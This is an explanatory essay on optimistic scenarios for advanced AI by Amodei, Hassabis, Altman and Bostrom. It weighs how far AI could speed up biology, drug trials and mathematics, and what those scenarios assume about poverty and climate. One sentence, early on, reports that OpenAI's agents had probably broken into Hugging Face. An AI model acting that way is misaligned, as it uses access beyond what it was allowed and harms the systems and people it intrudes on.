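# Optimistic scenarios for advanced AI: climate change, poverty, science and the arts, and what the scenarios assume

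## What do the optimistic scenarios promise, and who proposes them?

Optimistic scenarios for advanced AI describe a future in which artificial intelligence speeds up scientific research and the results make people healthier, richer and freer. The best known come from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who each head a company that builds AI systems. Economists and philosophers have worked on parts of these scenarios, among them Nick Bostrom, who wrote a book about what people would do with their lives if it all came true. The promises include cures for most diseases, a stable climate, an end to extreme poverty, and more time for art, study and play. These writers disagree about how fast this could happen, and they differ even more in how much of it they try to prove.

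### Powerful AI and extreme poverty

The clearest definition of the technology in question comes from Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. He avoids the commoner term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise and loaded with science fiction, and writes of "powerful AI" instead. By this he means a system with six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
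- It has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them alone, asking for clarification where necessary.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which read and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
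- The copies can work on unrelated problems or join forces on one.

Amodei summarizes all this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His forecasts cover the five to ten years after such a system exists, rather than after the essay's publication.

In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could take much longer. As of October 2026, part of his list describes working products. AI agents, programs that pursue a task with little supervision, use a computer much as an office worker does, and developers run many of them at once. Agents can also do damage this way. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That same month Fortune reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) that Altman believes the world has reached the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence improves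 so fast that nobody can foresee the results.

Hassabis is more reserved. McDowell (2026), introducing a conversation at Stanford, quotes him as placing the present in "the foothills of the singularity". In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a conversation with Manyika, Hassabis says current systems lack creativity and consistency (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). By creativity he means posing a question worth answering. By consistency he means that a model that solves olympiad problems may still slip on elementary mathematics when somebody rewords the question. He proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1910 to test whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Models have improved so much at mathematics since that conversation that the elementary slips are now weak evidence, but his doubt about creativity is harder to settle.

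The World Bank sets the line for extreme poverty at $3 per person per day, adjusted for what money buys in each country. People below that line tend to go without basic needs such as food and shelter (Mahler, 2026, *Extreme Poverty*). According to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, they number 811 million in 2026, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990. For 2024, the World Bank (2026) estimates 824 million, about one person in ten.

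Older promises to end extreme poverty often use a lower poverty line. The World Bank raised the line from $2.15 to $3 a day in June 2025, and according to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025), the change added 125 million people to the count without making anybody poorer. For these promises, the trend matters more than the definition. About 60% of people lived in extreme poverty in 1950 and about 10% do today, but Mahler calculates that the share would rise to around 15% by 2050 if countries stay on their present paths. Ending extreme poverty would therefore require restarting a decline that has stalled.

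### The scenarios in their authors' terms

Amodei covers five areas, and his confidence drops over the first four. He is most confident about biology and health, where he predicts that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, mainly because he thinks it could increase the rate of key discoveries at least tenfold. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". It would bring prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, cuts of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, and perhaps a human lifespan of 150 years. He admits that he has no rigorous method for making this list and that its details will almost certainly prove wrong.

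Amodei makes a similar forecast for neuroscience and mental health, for much the same reasons. He guesses that researchers could learn to cure or prevent most mental illness in those years, though he is less sure about conditions that stem from brain structure, such as psychopathy.

He is "not as confident" about economic development and poverty, because an economy runs on human institutions, some of them corrupt, and extra intelligence helps less with changing institutions than with designing drugs. He is most optimistic about bringing health treatments to poor countries, and calls himself hopeful but not confident about rapid growth. On peace and governance, he sees no strong reason to believe that AI inherently favours democracy, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

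He discusses his last area, work and meaning, only briefly because he lacks clear answers. He expects people to find meaning in relationships and in difficult pursuits that nobody pays for. He considers it a harder problem how they would earn a living once AI does nearly everything well and cheaply. He mentions a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, but suspects it would be only a small part of the solution.

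Hassabis emphasises science. He told the Stanford audience that DeepMind's business plan in 2010 was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He hopes the result will be "radical abundance". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* that Hassabis predicts a golden era of discovery within 10 to 15 years, with personalised medicine and new materials that ease the energy crisis through fusion or better solar power.

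To get there, Hassabis picks what he calls "root node problems". He pictures knowledge as a tree, on which solving a problem near the root opens whole branches of further research. To judge whether today's methods can solve such a problem, he asks whether the answer is one of an enormous number of possible combinations, whether there is enough data (or a good enough simulator) to learn which combinations are plausible, and whether the search has a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein folding met all three conditions. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, learned from about 150,000 known structures and then predicted about 200 million. A corrupt ministry or a deadlocked climate negotiation has no such quantity to maximise, so success with proteins is weak evidence about problems of that kind.

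Altman (2024), in *The Intelligence Age*, foresees shared prosperity within a couple of decades, provided that computing becomes cheap and its benefits spread widely. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, highlights his boldest claim, that AI could surpass human intelligence in that time. If "a few" means two to four, this would happen between 2030 and 2035. Siegler quotes a passage in which Altman expects that triumphs such as fixing the climate, establishing a space colony and completing physics will eventually become commonplace. heise online, in *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, notes his warning that scarce computing power could lead to wars and leave AI as a tool for the rich.

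Nine months later, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman explained in more detail how this would happen. In his account, AI helps researchers build better AI, robots build more robots and datacentres, and the cost of intelligence falls towards the cost of electricity. In the 2030s both intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant". He thinks daily life might change less than that suggests, because people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

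In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes, without forecasting it, that technology has matured, machines can do all the work, and humanity has dealt with its great political problems. He then asks what would be left for people to do. Losing paid work is the smaller problem, since the retired and the rich already manage without it. If machines could also raise children better than parents do, or give someone a fit body without exercise, many unpaid activities would lose their practical point too. Bostrom looks for what would still be worthwhile in pleasure, in activities that people value for their own sake, and in purposes that they set for themselves or get from their traditions. Amodei makes a related point when he remarks that he enjoys cycling up a mountain even though somebody else is much faster.

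The company heads write little about climate change. Amodei gives it one four-sentence paragraph in his section on poverty, because he thinks warming will hurt the developing world most. He expects AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat, and so make climate policy much cheaper and less disruptive. He gives no date, tonnage or probability, and he concedes that technology is only one of the things holding progress back. Altman mentions fixing the climate as one item in a list. Hassabis treats climate change as a problem of finding better energy technology. None of them estimates how much warming AI would avoid.

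### From cheap intelligence to better lives

In most of these scenarios, intelligence becomes cheap, which speeds up discovery. Discoveries become usable technology, the technology reaches people everywhere, and their lives improve. Malaria, which Amodei discusses, is an example. Many AI systems working as researchers, at little cost, might design a vaccine that protects after one dose. Before the vaccine could reduce child deaths, a manufacturer would have to produce it, a clinical trial would have to show that it works, and health services would have to buy it and carry it to villages.

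Amodei argues hardest for the middle of this chain. In the essay, he assumes that powerful AI is coming, without trying to prove it. He also assumes that it will be aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, and remarks that an unaligned AI would take the discussion back to risks. He makes a detailed case for faster discovery in biology and also argues for the step from discovery to treatment. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting their small effects takes huge studies. The mRNA vaccines against COVID, by contrast, worked so well that regulators approved them in nine months. He defends wide deployment mainly for health, citing the eradication of smallpox as a precedent.

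AlphaFold is Hassabis's finished example of faster discovery. It is also, to some extent, an example of wide deployment, because DeepMind gave the predicted structures away and some three million researchers use them. But much work remains between predicting a protein's shape and treating a patient. Lichtenberg reports that in February 2026 the cancer drugs of Isomorphic Labs, the Google spin-off that Hassabis set to work on "solving" disease, were still in preclinical trials, the stage before tests on people. In that interview, Hassabis predicts larger gains in medicine and energy but does not explain how they would reach poor households.

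Altman spends most of his argument on the first link, the falling price of intelligence, and treats discovery as its natural result. He thinks wide deployment will take deliberate work. Once developers have solved alignment, he wants superintelligence to become cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", but how to achieve this is the least developed part of his essay. OpenAI returned to the question in April 2026 with a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which, as Goldman (2026) reports, reopens questions from the tax system to the length of the workday. Altman infers from history that lives will improve. He writes that a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago would think many modern jobs fake, but would also see people with plenty of food and unimaginable luxuries.

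Bostrom assumes every link up to wide deployment and asks only whether good lives follow. So none of the four defends the whole chain, and a gap at any link matters because all five must hold. A reader who gives each link an independent 80% chance should give the complete scenario about 33%. This is only an illustration, since success at one link may well make the next easier, but it shows how someone can find every step of a hopeful essay plausible and still doubt its conclusion.

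### Forecasts, conditionals and goals

The scenarios mix three kinds of statement, and each needs a different test. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a date. Altman wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would likely bring systems able to "figure out novel insights" and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. Readers can check both forecasts against what happens, as far as his wording allows.

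Altman writes that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", people can in theory have anything else. This is a claim about what would happen if those conditions were met, and it depends heavily on good governance. It could be true even if good governance never arrives, so evidence for it does not show whether the good result is likely. Nearly all of Amodei's essay is conditional in the same way. He says at the outset that he is describing a world in which everything goes right, and near the end that he does not know whether that world is realistic.

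A goal is a result that somebody proposes to work towards. Amodei's best-known figure, growth of 20% a year in the developing world, is a goal. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with the help of AI and half from the spread of new technology. He calls it "a dream scenario, not what happens by default". It would be unfair to treat the figure as his prediction, and equally wrong to cite it as evidence that poor countries will grow that fast. It is fair to ask whether the goal is feasible and who would have to do what to reach it.

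In practice these kinds of statement are mixed, sometimes within a few lines. On health in poor countries, Amodei first forecasts that perhaps half of the benefits of AI could reach even the poorest within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of powerful AI. He then suggests a goal, that the developing world should by then be healthier than the developed world is today. He says this would take, among other things, a huge effort in philanthropy and political advocacy, which makes the goal conditional on other people's work. All three statements are reasonable in context, but the goal becomes misleading when someone repeats it with the forecast's date and leaves out the effort it requires.

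### The dissenters

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly whatever the technology can do. If they are right, the scenarios are more plausible for laboratory research than for deployment, and Amodei's timeline of 5 to 10 years looks far too short.

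Other critics see salesmanship. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts at thought. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a sympathetic commentary for readers who favour growth and abundance, still calls him "hardly a disinterested observer". Goldman reports that some critics see OpenAI's policy proposals as a cover for "regulatory nihilism", meaning an escape from regulation. All three company heads gain if the public believes them, which is a good reason to check their claims against independent evidence but does not make the claims false. Amodei himself wrote that AI companies praising the benefits of AI can "come off like propagandists", and gave this as one reason he had said so little about those benefits before.

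The remaining group accepts that the benefits could be real but thinks the transition, the years in which advanced AI arrives and institutions have not yet adjusted, is too dangerous to accept without scrutiny. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, thanks Altman for setting out his views but objects to their reassurance, because "the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman and Amodei both make their hopes conditional on AI being safe, and Mowshowitz doubts that it will be unless people do a great deal to make it so.

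## How much faster could advanced AI make scientific research?

Amodei's compressed 21st century depends on how much more research gets done when intelligence becomes plentiful and everything else stays the same. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence, borrowing from economics, where a marginal return is what one more unit of labour, land or capital would add. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. A laboratory may likewise be short of something other than intelligent people, in which case a datacentre full of intelligent machines would be idle much of the time.

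Amodei expects advanced AI to speed up some fields more than others, depending on what each field needs besides intelligence. He doesn't believe that superior intelligence would solve everything within days, because building hardware and growing cells take time. He also doesn't believe that it would add almost nothing, because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very capable people would solve much sooner.

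### Five limits on intelligence

The first limit he lists is the speed of the outside world. Cells divide and mice age at their own pace, and a scientist who needs the result of one experiment to design the next has to wait for each to finish. Developing a cure for cancer may therefore take a minimum amount of time that more thinking cannot shorten.

Research also needs data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, unless they got a bigger accelerator built sooner.

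Some systems are inherently too complex to predict reliably. One example is the three-body problem, calculating how three objects, such as stars, move under each other's gravity. This motion is generally chaotic, meaning that tiny errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the error doubled every year, measuring the starting positions a thousand times more accurately would extend a useful forecast by only about ten years.

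Human laws, habits and ethical limits also constrain research. Nuclear power works, but Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fear have greatly reduced its impact. An aligned AI would not break the rules on clinical trials to get an answer sooner. Finally, physical laws set limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits how much computing fits into a given space.

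Amodei expects every limit except the laws of physics to loosen over time. AI might develop cell cultures for experiments that now require live animals, or help governments reform the rules for trials. AI would therefore achieve less in its first years than later. His forecast covers only 5 to 10 years, so it matters how quickly the limits loosen, but he gives no general estimate of this.

### The case for ten times as many discoveries

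Many biologists doubt that AI can transform their field, because a program that analyses data cannot make the data better. Amodei replies that he means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new ways to measure things.

He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. Most are techniques for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as CRISPR, which edits genes, and optogenetics, which makes nerve cells fire when light shines on them. He thinks such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

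Amodei's first piece of evidence is that a tiny number of people make these breakthroughs, often the same people repeatedly. To him this suggests skill, because lengthy random searching would spread the successes more widely. But success also brings grants, equipment and good students, so a laboratory with one breakthrough has a better chance of a second even if its head is no cleverer than the competition. The kind of skill also matters. In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis calls asking the right question the hardest part of science. If repeat discoverers are people who choose questions well, millions of copies of an excellent problem-solver would not multiply their output. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the ability to choose questions well, so the objection concerns whether such a system will arrive soon.

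He also argues that scientists could have made many of these discoveries years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. This is a good example of a missed connection, although it was harder to spot than it now looks, because nobody in 1990 knew which bacterial curiosity would matter. In his other example, the mRNA vaccine, the inventor had the idea but the scientific community failed to support it, which is a constraint from humans rather than a missed connection. AlphaFold fits the argument worst, because it learned from protein structures that biologists had spent 30 to 40 years working out with a great deal of expensive equipment. Hassabis says that these were just about enough, so even a genius could not have trained it in 1990.

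Finally, Amodei believes that many of the discoveries, perhaps most, are independent, so researchers could pursue them all at once. But AlphaFold depended on decades of progress in imaging, and gene editing is of little use to a doctor who doesn't know the gene's sequence. Ideas that scientists have already overlooked are more likely to be independent than ideas that will build on them, and a century of progress would need both.

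Suppose all three premises hold and breakthroughs come ten times as often. If breakthroughs account for half of biology's progress and the other half continues at its old pace, the whole field moves 5.5 times as fast. That would give 55 years of progress in a decade, the bottom of Amodei's range. He reaches higher figures because he thinks everything else in biology mostly follows from the breakthroughs.

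Some readers find him too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years, without arguing that progress would stop there. Amodei addresses this in a footnote, where he says he expects AI to build better AI but thinks the extra intelligence would soon run into the other limits. How much faster research could go therefore depends largely on how restrictive those limits are.

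### One slow stage

Amodei says he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate. The shorter period is harder because researchers have to run an experiment, learn from it and run another, and some of these rounds are unavoidable. A discovery that needs five rounds of eight months takes at least 40 months. A century of progress in one year would require animal experiments and new laboratory instruments to work at the first attempt. A decade leaves time for several rounds, and thousands of projects can go through them at the same time.

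The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out the arithmetic of such delays in the 1960s, for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. Let *p* be the share of the original time that can go faster, and *s* the number of times faster it goes. Then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In the United States, a new drug often needs 12 to 15 years from research to approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026). If a programme takes 12 years, 7 of them for clinical trials, and AI makes the other 5 years of work ten times faster, those 5 years shrink to 6 months. The programme then takes 7.5 years, a speed-up of 1.6 times. Even if the other work took no time, the trials would still take 7 years, limiting the speed-up to about 1.7 times. Beyond a certain point, more capable AI would hardly speed up the programme unless it also shortened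 the trials.

If ten such programmes run at once and all succeed, they produce ten drugs instead of one, but patients still wait 12 years for any of them. Engineers call the time one job takes latency, and the number of jobs finished per year throughput. Reports of faster science often mix the two. One automated chemistry system completed 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times the manual rate, partly because it handled 16 samples in parallel.

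Compressing a century of progress into a decade would require finishing each drug programme sooner, as well as completing more of them each year, because each generation of drugs builds on what doctors learned from the last. A century has room for eight 12-year programmes in a row, but a decade has room for only one, even if each is shortened to 7.5 years. Running thousands of projects in parallel could make up for some of the lost generations, but it could not supply lessons that come only from watching patients.

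Amdahl's formula assumes that nothing can replace the slow stage. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for partial replacement. In his model, the effect of AI on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Better simulation, for instance, would weaken a bottleneck if it let researchers skip some slow experiments.

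### Can AI shorten the trials?

Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could get through in about one year rather than 7, which would cut the programme in the example to 1.5 years, an eightfold speed-up. Most of the disagreement about medicine is over whether that is possible.

Statistics partly support Amodei's argument. The number of patients that a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many, and doctors can recruit them sooner. Amodei also hopes that AI will produce better cell and animal models, or even simulations, that predict how people will respond. Hassabis wants to build a virtual cell realistic enough that researchers could run experiments on it, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in a laboratory, and use the laboratory mainly to check the results. He has wanted to do this for more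 than twenty years, and he describes the next steps as modelling a single pathway of interacting molecules and then a yeast cell.

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, replies to a later interview in which Amodei repeated the one-year figure. She argues that he confuses a trial's chance of success with the time it takes. Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can test candidate drugs on a type of rat that predicts the human response unusually well, and about 84% of the large final trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet those trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are rare and researchers must wait for enough of them. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

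This example is evidence against the claim that reliable drugs make for quick trials. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's point about large effects, since a trial of a drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need far fewer volunteers. But researchers would still have to wait for fractures in the comparison group and for any side effects in the people who took the drug. The COVID vaccines that Amodei cites were easier to test because the disease was spreading fast. Testing a drug against ageing could take decades, because researchers would have to show that people who took it lived longer.

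A biomarker could remove much of that wait. If regulators accept bone density as a reliable predictor of fractures, a trial can measure density and stop early. AI could help find such markers by comparing data from many trials. But Teslo reports that the effort to qualify bone density took 12 years, delayed by scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process. She also points out that AI needs more data from human trials to learn to predict human responses well. She therefore proposes changing the rules to speed up small early trials. Australia lets most of them start once an ethics committee approves them, and people in the industry told her informally that this gets drugs to the first volunteers about twice as fast as in the United States.

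Present estimates for AI in the running of trials are far more modest than a cut from 7 years to 1. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development calculates that AI agents could shorten the clinical development of cancer drugs by about 10 weeks, according to Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026). Another analysis, which Axios cites in its report on OpenAI's lobbying, puts the possible cut at more than 20%. Applied to the 12-year example, these figures give:

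| Change to the programme | Early work (years) | Trials (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Early work ten times faster | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Same, with trials 10 weeks shorter | 0.5 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Same, with trials 20% shorter | 0.5 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Same, with trials of one year | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 8 |

If trials stay slow, faster early research may just create a queue of drugs waiting for trials. In Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026), the investment analyst Brendan Smith describes the hope as "more shots on goal", meaning more candidate drugs. But if hospitals could take on only 100 new candidates a year, and 8% of those eventually won approval, raising the supply to 1,000 a year with AI would still lead to 8 approvals, and 900 candidates would join the queue each year.

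Better drug candidates would help more. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that PitchBook, a firm that sells data to investors, thinks AI could raise the chance of success from about 8% to 18%. The same hospitals would then produce 18 approvals a year without any trial becoming shorter. The 18% is a hopeful projection from early results, and it assumes that they will persist through the later stages, where many drugs fail.

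### Estimates for laboratory research

Most biomedical projects end in a published paper and never reach a trial. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 speed-ups for such projects from 16 publications. It estimates that the AI of the time could make research about twice as fast. For much more advanced systems, it assumes that mental work, such as reading, planning and writing, goes 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster.

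They then apply these rates to a hypothetical 36-month project. Mental work takes 24 months and laboratory work takes 12, including 3 months of biological waiting time that nobody can shorten. With the advanced AI, the mental work takes about a quarter of a month and the rest of the laboratory work a little over a third of a month, but the biological waiting still takes 3 months. The total falls to 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up, and biological waiting grows from 8% of the project to 83%. The calculation is Amdahl's law with the fixed part written separately.

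The tenfold result therefore depends heavily on those 3 months. If the biology took 6 of the 12 laboratory months, the project would last about 6.5 months and the speed-up would fall to 5.6. The estimate also counts publication as mental work, although much of that time is waiting. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, peer review took 17 weeks, but reviewers spent only about six hours on each round. AI could remove the wait only if journals changed how they work.

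The 36 months also exclude the time needed to get funding. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, puts the time from submitting a grant application to receiving the award at 12 to 18 months. Adding 15 months to the project both with and without AI reduces the speed-up from tenfold to 2.7-fold. Funders could decide faster if they wanted to, and AI might help them do so.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also showed their assumptions to eight senior biomedical researchers. Seven of the eight thought the assumed speed-ups were too high for generating hypotheses and for running experiments. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. The sample is tiny and AI has improved a great deal since the survey, so I give their doubts about hypotheses little weight. Their point about experiments holds up better. One of them remarked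 that taking blood from 200 people requires a certain amount of time, and a smarter model does not shorten it.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The calculations so far treat every project as equally difficult. Economists have found that progress becomes more expensive as a field advances. They start from an idea production function, an equation that relates new ideas to the people looking for them. In its simplest form:

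growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) finds that research productivity in the United States has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, or about 5% a year. Research effort grew 23-fold over that period, while the growth rate of technology fell somewhat. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and productivity has also fallen in research on crop yields, cancer and heart disease. If productivity stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep improving technology by the same percentage every year, and ten times as many would make it grow ten times as fast. Because productivity has fallen, societies have had to keep adding researchers to sustain steady progress.

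Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, so the same absolute gain counts for less once a technology is already good. The 41-fold decline therefore does not mean that a scientist today is 41 times less useful. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that other economists dispute the finding. Some argue that the measurement is flawed, and others that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce. Still, anyone who expects ten times as many researchers to bring ten times the progress for decades has to explain why AI would stop research productivity from falling.

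MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think sheer numbers could overcome it. They use a fuller version of the equation:

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, so 100 times the effort makes research only about 32 times faster. The exponent β, set at 2.4, reflects ideas getting harder to find as technology advances.

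For a century of progress to happen in a decade, research effort would first have to jump about 21.5-fold, making progress ten times faster, and then grow by 40% a year to keep that pace as new ideas become harder to find. Over ten years, the total increase is roughly 600-fold. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade after AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in total. Under the same equation, that increase would produce more than 300 years of progress.

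That result assumes that research consists only of thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge the need for equipment and slow experiments, but reply that AI could design each experiment far better, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. However, according to one of their footnotes, if researchers first do the tasks that are easy to share among many workers, and the remaining tasks have to happen in sequence, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress only about 13 times faster. Once they also account for ideas getting harder to find, they concede that a century of progress in a decade is no longer clearly achievable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise leaves open whether automation would outweigh the rising difficulty of research.

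More output could also hide a lack of progress. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* describes what Kapoor and Narayanan call the production-progress gap, in which the number of publications has grown enormously over the past century while measures of breakthroughs have flattened. AI that writes papers faster without easing the bottlenecks would probably widen this gap.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also respond to the problem of slow experiments by saying that their forecast is for average progress across all fields. Mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments could advance fast enough to bring the average to a century of progress in a decade, even if medicine made no progress. They may be right, but because their forecast could come true without any new treatments, it lends little support to Amodei's hopes for health.

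## What has AI added to science so far?

AI has its best scientific record in fields where researchers can check an answer quickly. It has predicted protein structures that match experiments and proved theorems that a computer can verify line by line. In medicine and materials science, where researchers have to test a drug on patients or make a material in the lab, AI has produced many candidates, but few have become treatments or products.

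### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Before AlphaFold, biologists found the shape by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein or by imaging frozen samples with an electron microscope, which could take years for a single protein. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence and gives a confidence score for each part of its prediction.

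DeepMind tested AlphaFold in 2020 at CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a typical error of about 1 ångström along the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry had an error of 2.8 ångströms. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

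AlphaFold has replaced some experiments but not all. Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with measurements from crystals and found a typical difference of 1.0 ångström, compared with 0.6 between two experimental structures of the same protein crystallised in different ways. Some parts of the predictions that AlphaFold had marked as highly reliable were wrong. The prediction is often enough for a biologist who wants to know roughly how a protein folds, but a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket on the protein's surface usually needs the experiment.

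AlphaFold may even have led to more experiments. Google DeepMind cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a group that studies innovation policy, in which researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. AlphaFold could plausibly have this effect, because a predicted shape helps crystallographers interpret otherwise ambiguous X-ray data. But productive laboratories may also adopt new tools sooner, so AlphaFold may not have caused the whole difference, which is in any case much smaller than a tenfold increase in discoveries.

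### Hundreds of proofs at once

Mathematics has moved much faster. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers containing solutions that the mathematician who maintains the list had missed.

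The results of 2026 are harder to dismiss. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The solutions cost about $2,000 in computing altogether. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and check it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

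Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. They cover 372 groups of related results, from number theory to computer science. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give percentages for the release, which work out roughly as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems that OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 |
| Groups of results that it published | 372 |
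| Problems that OpenAI claims the model fully solved | about 234 (63%) |
| Results with a complete machine-checked proof | about 156 (42%) |

The model therefore produced something publishable on about 9% of the problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. If the failed attempts took just as long, each result took about 32 hours including the failures, which is still very little for a problem that specialists had left open.

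The machine-checked proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. This practically rules out a hidden gap in the argument. But Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. If someone defines a term slightly wrongly, the program may accept a valid proof of a different theorem, so a person has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

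Most of the manuscripts in OpenAI's release did not have machine-checked main results. In late November, the share that did was still about 42%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign in one manuscript also invalidated two that depended on it. OpenAI withdrew all three and corrected 14 others.

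### What outside mathematicians think

Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, in the proofs that nobody has formalized in Lean. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI also claims that nearly every paper came from a single agent given a single prompt. Sutherland recommends treating this claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

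The results also vary in importance. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area of number theory and found seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI garbage, while Hector Pasten in Chile thought the papers he saw cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas of Harvard considers the release the start of a new era.

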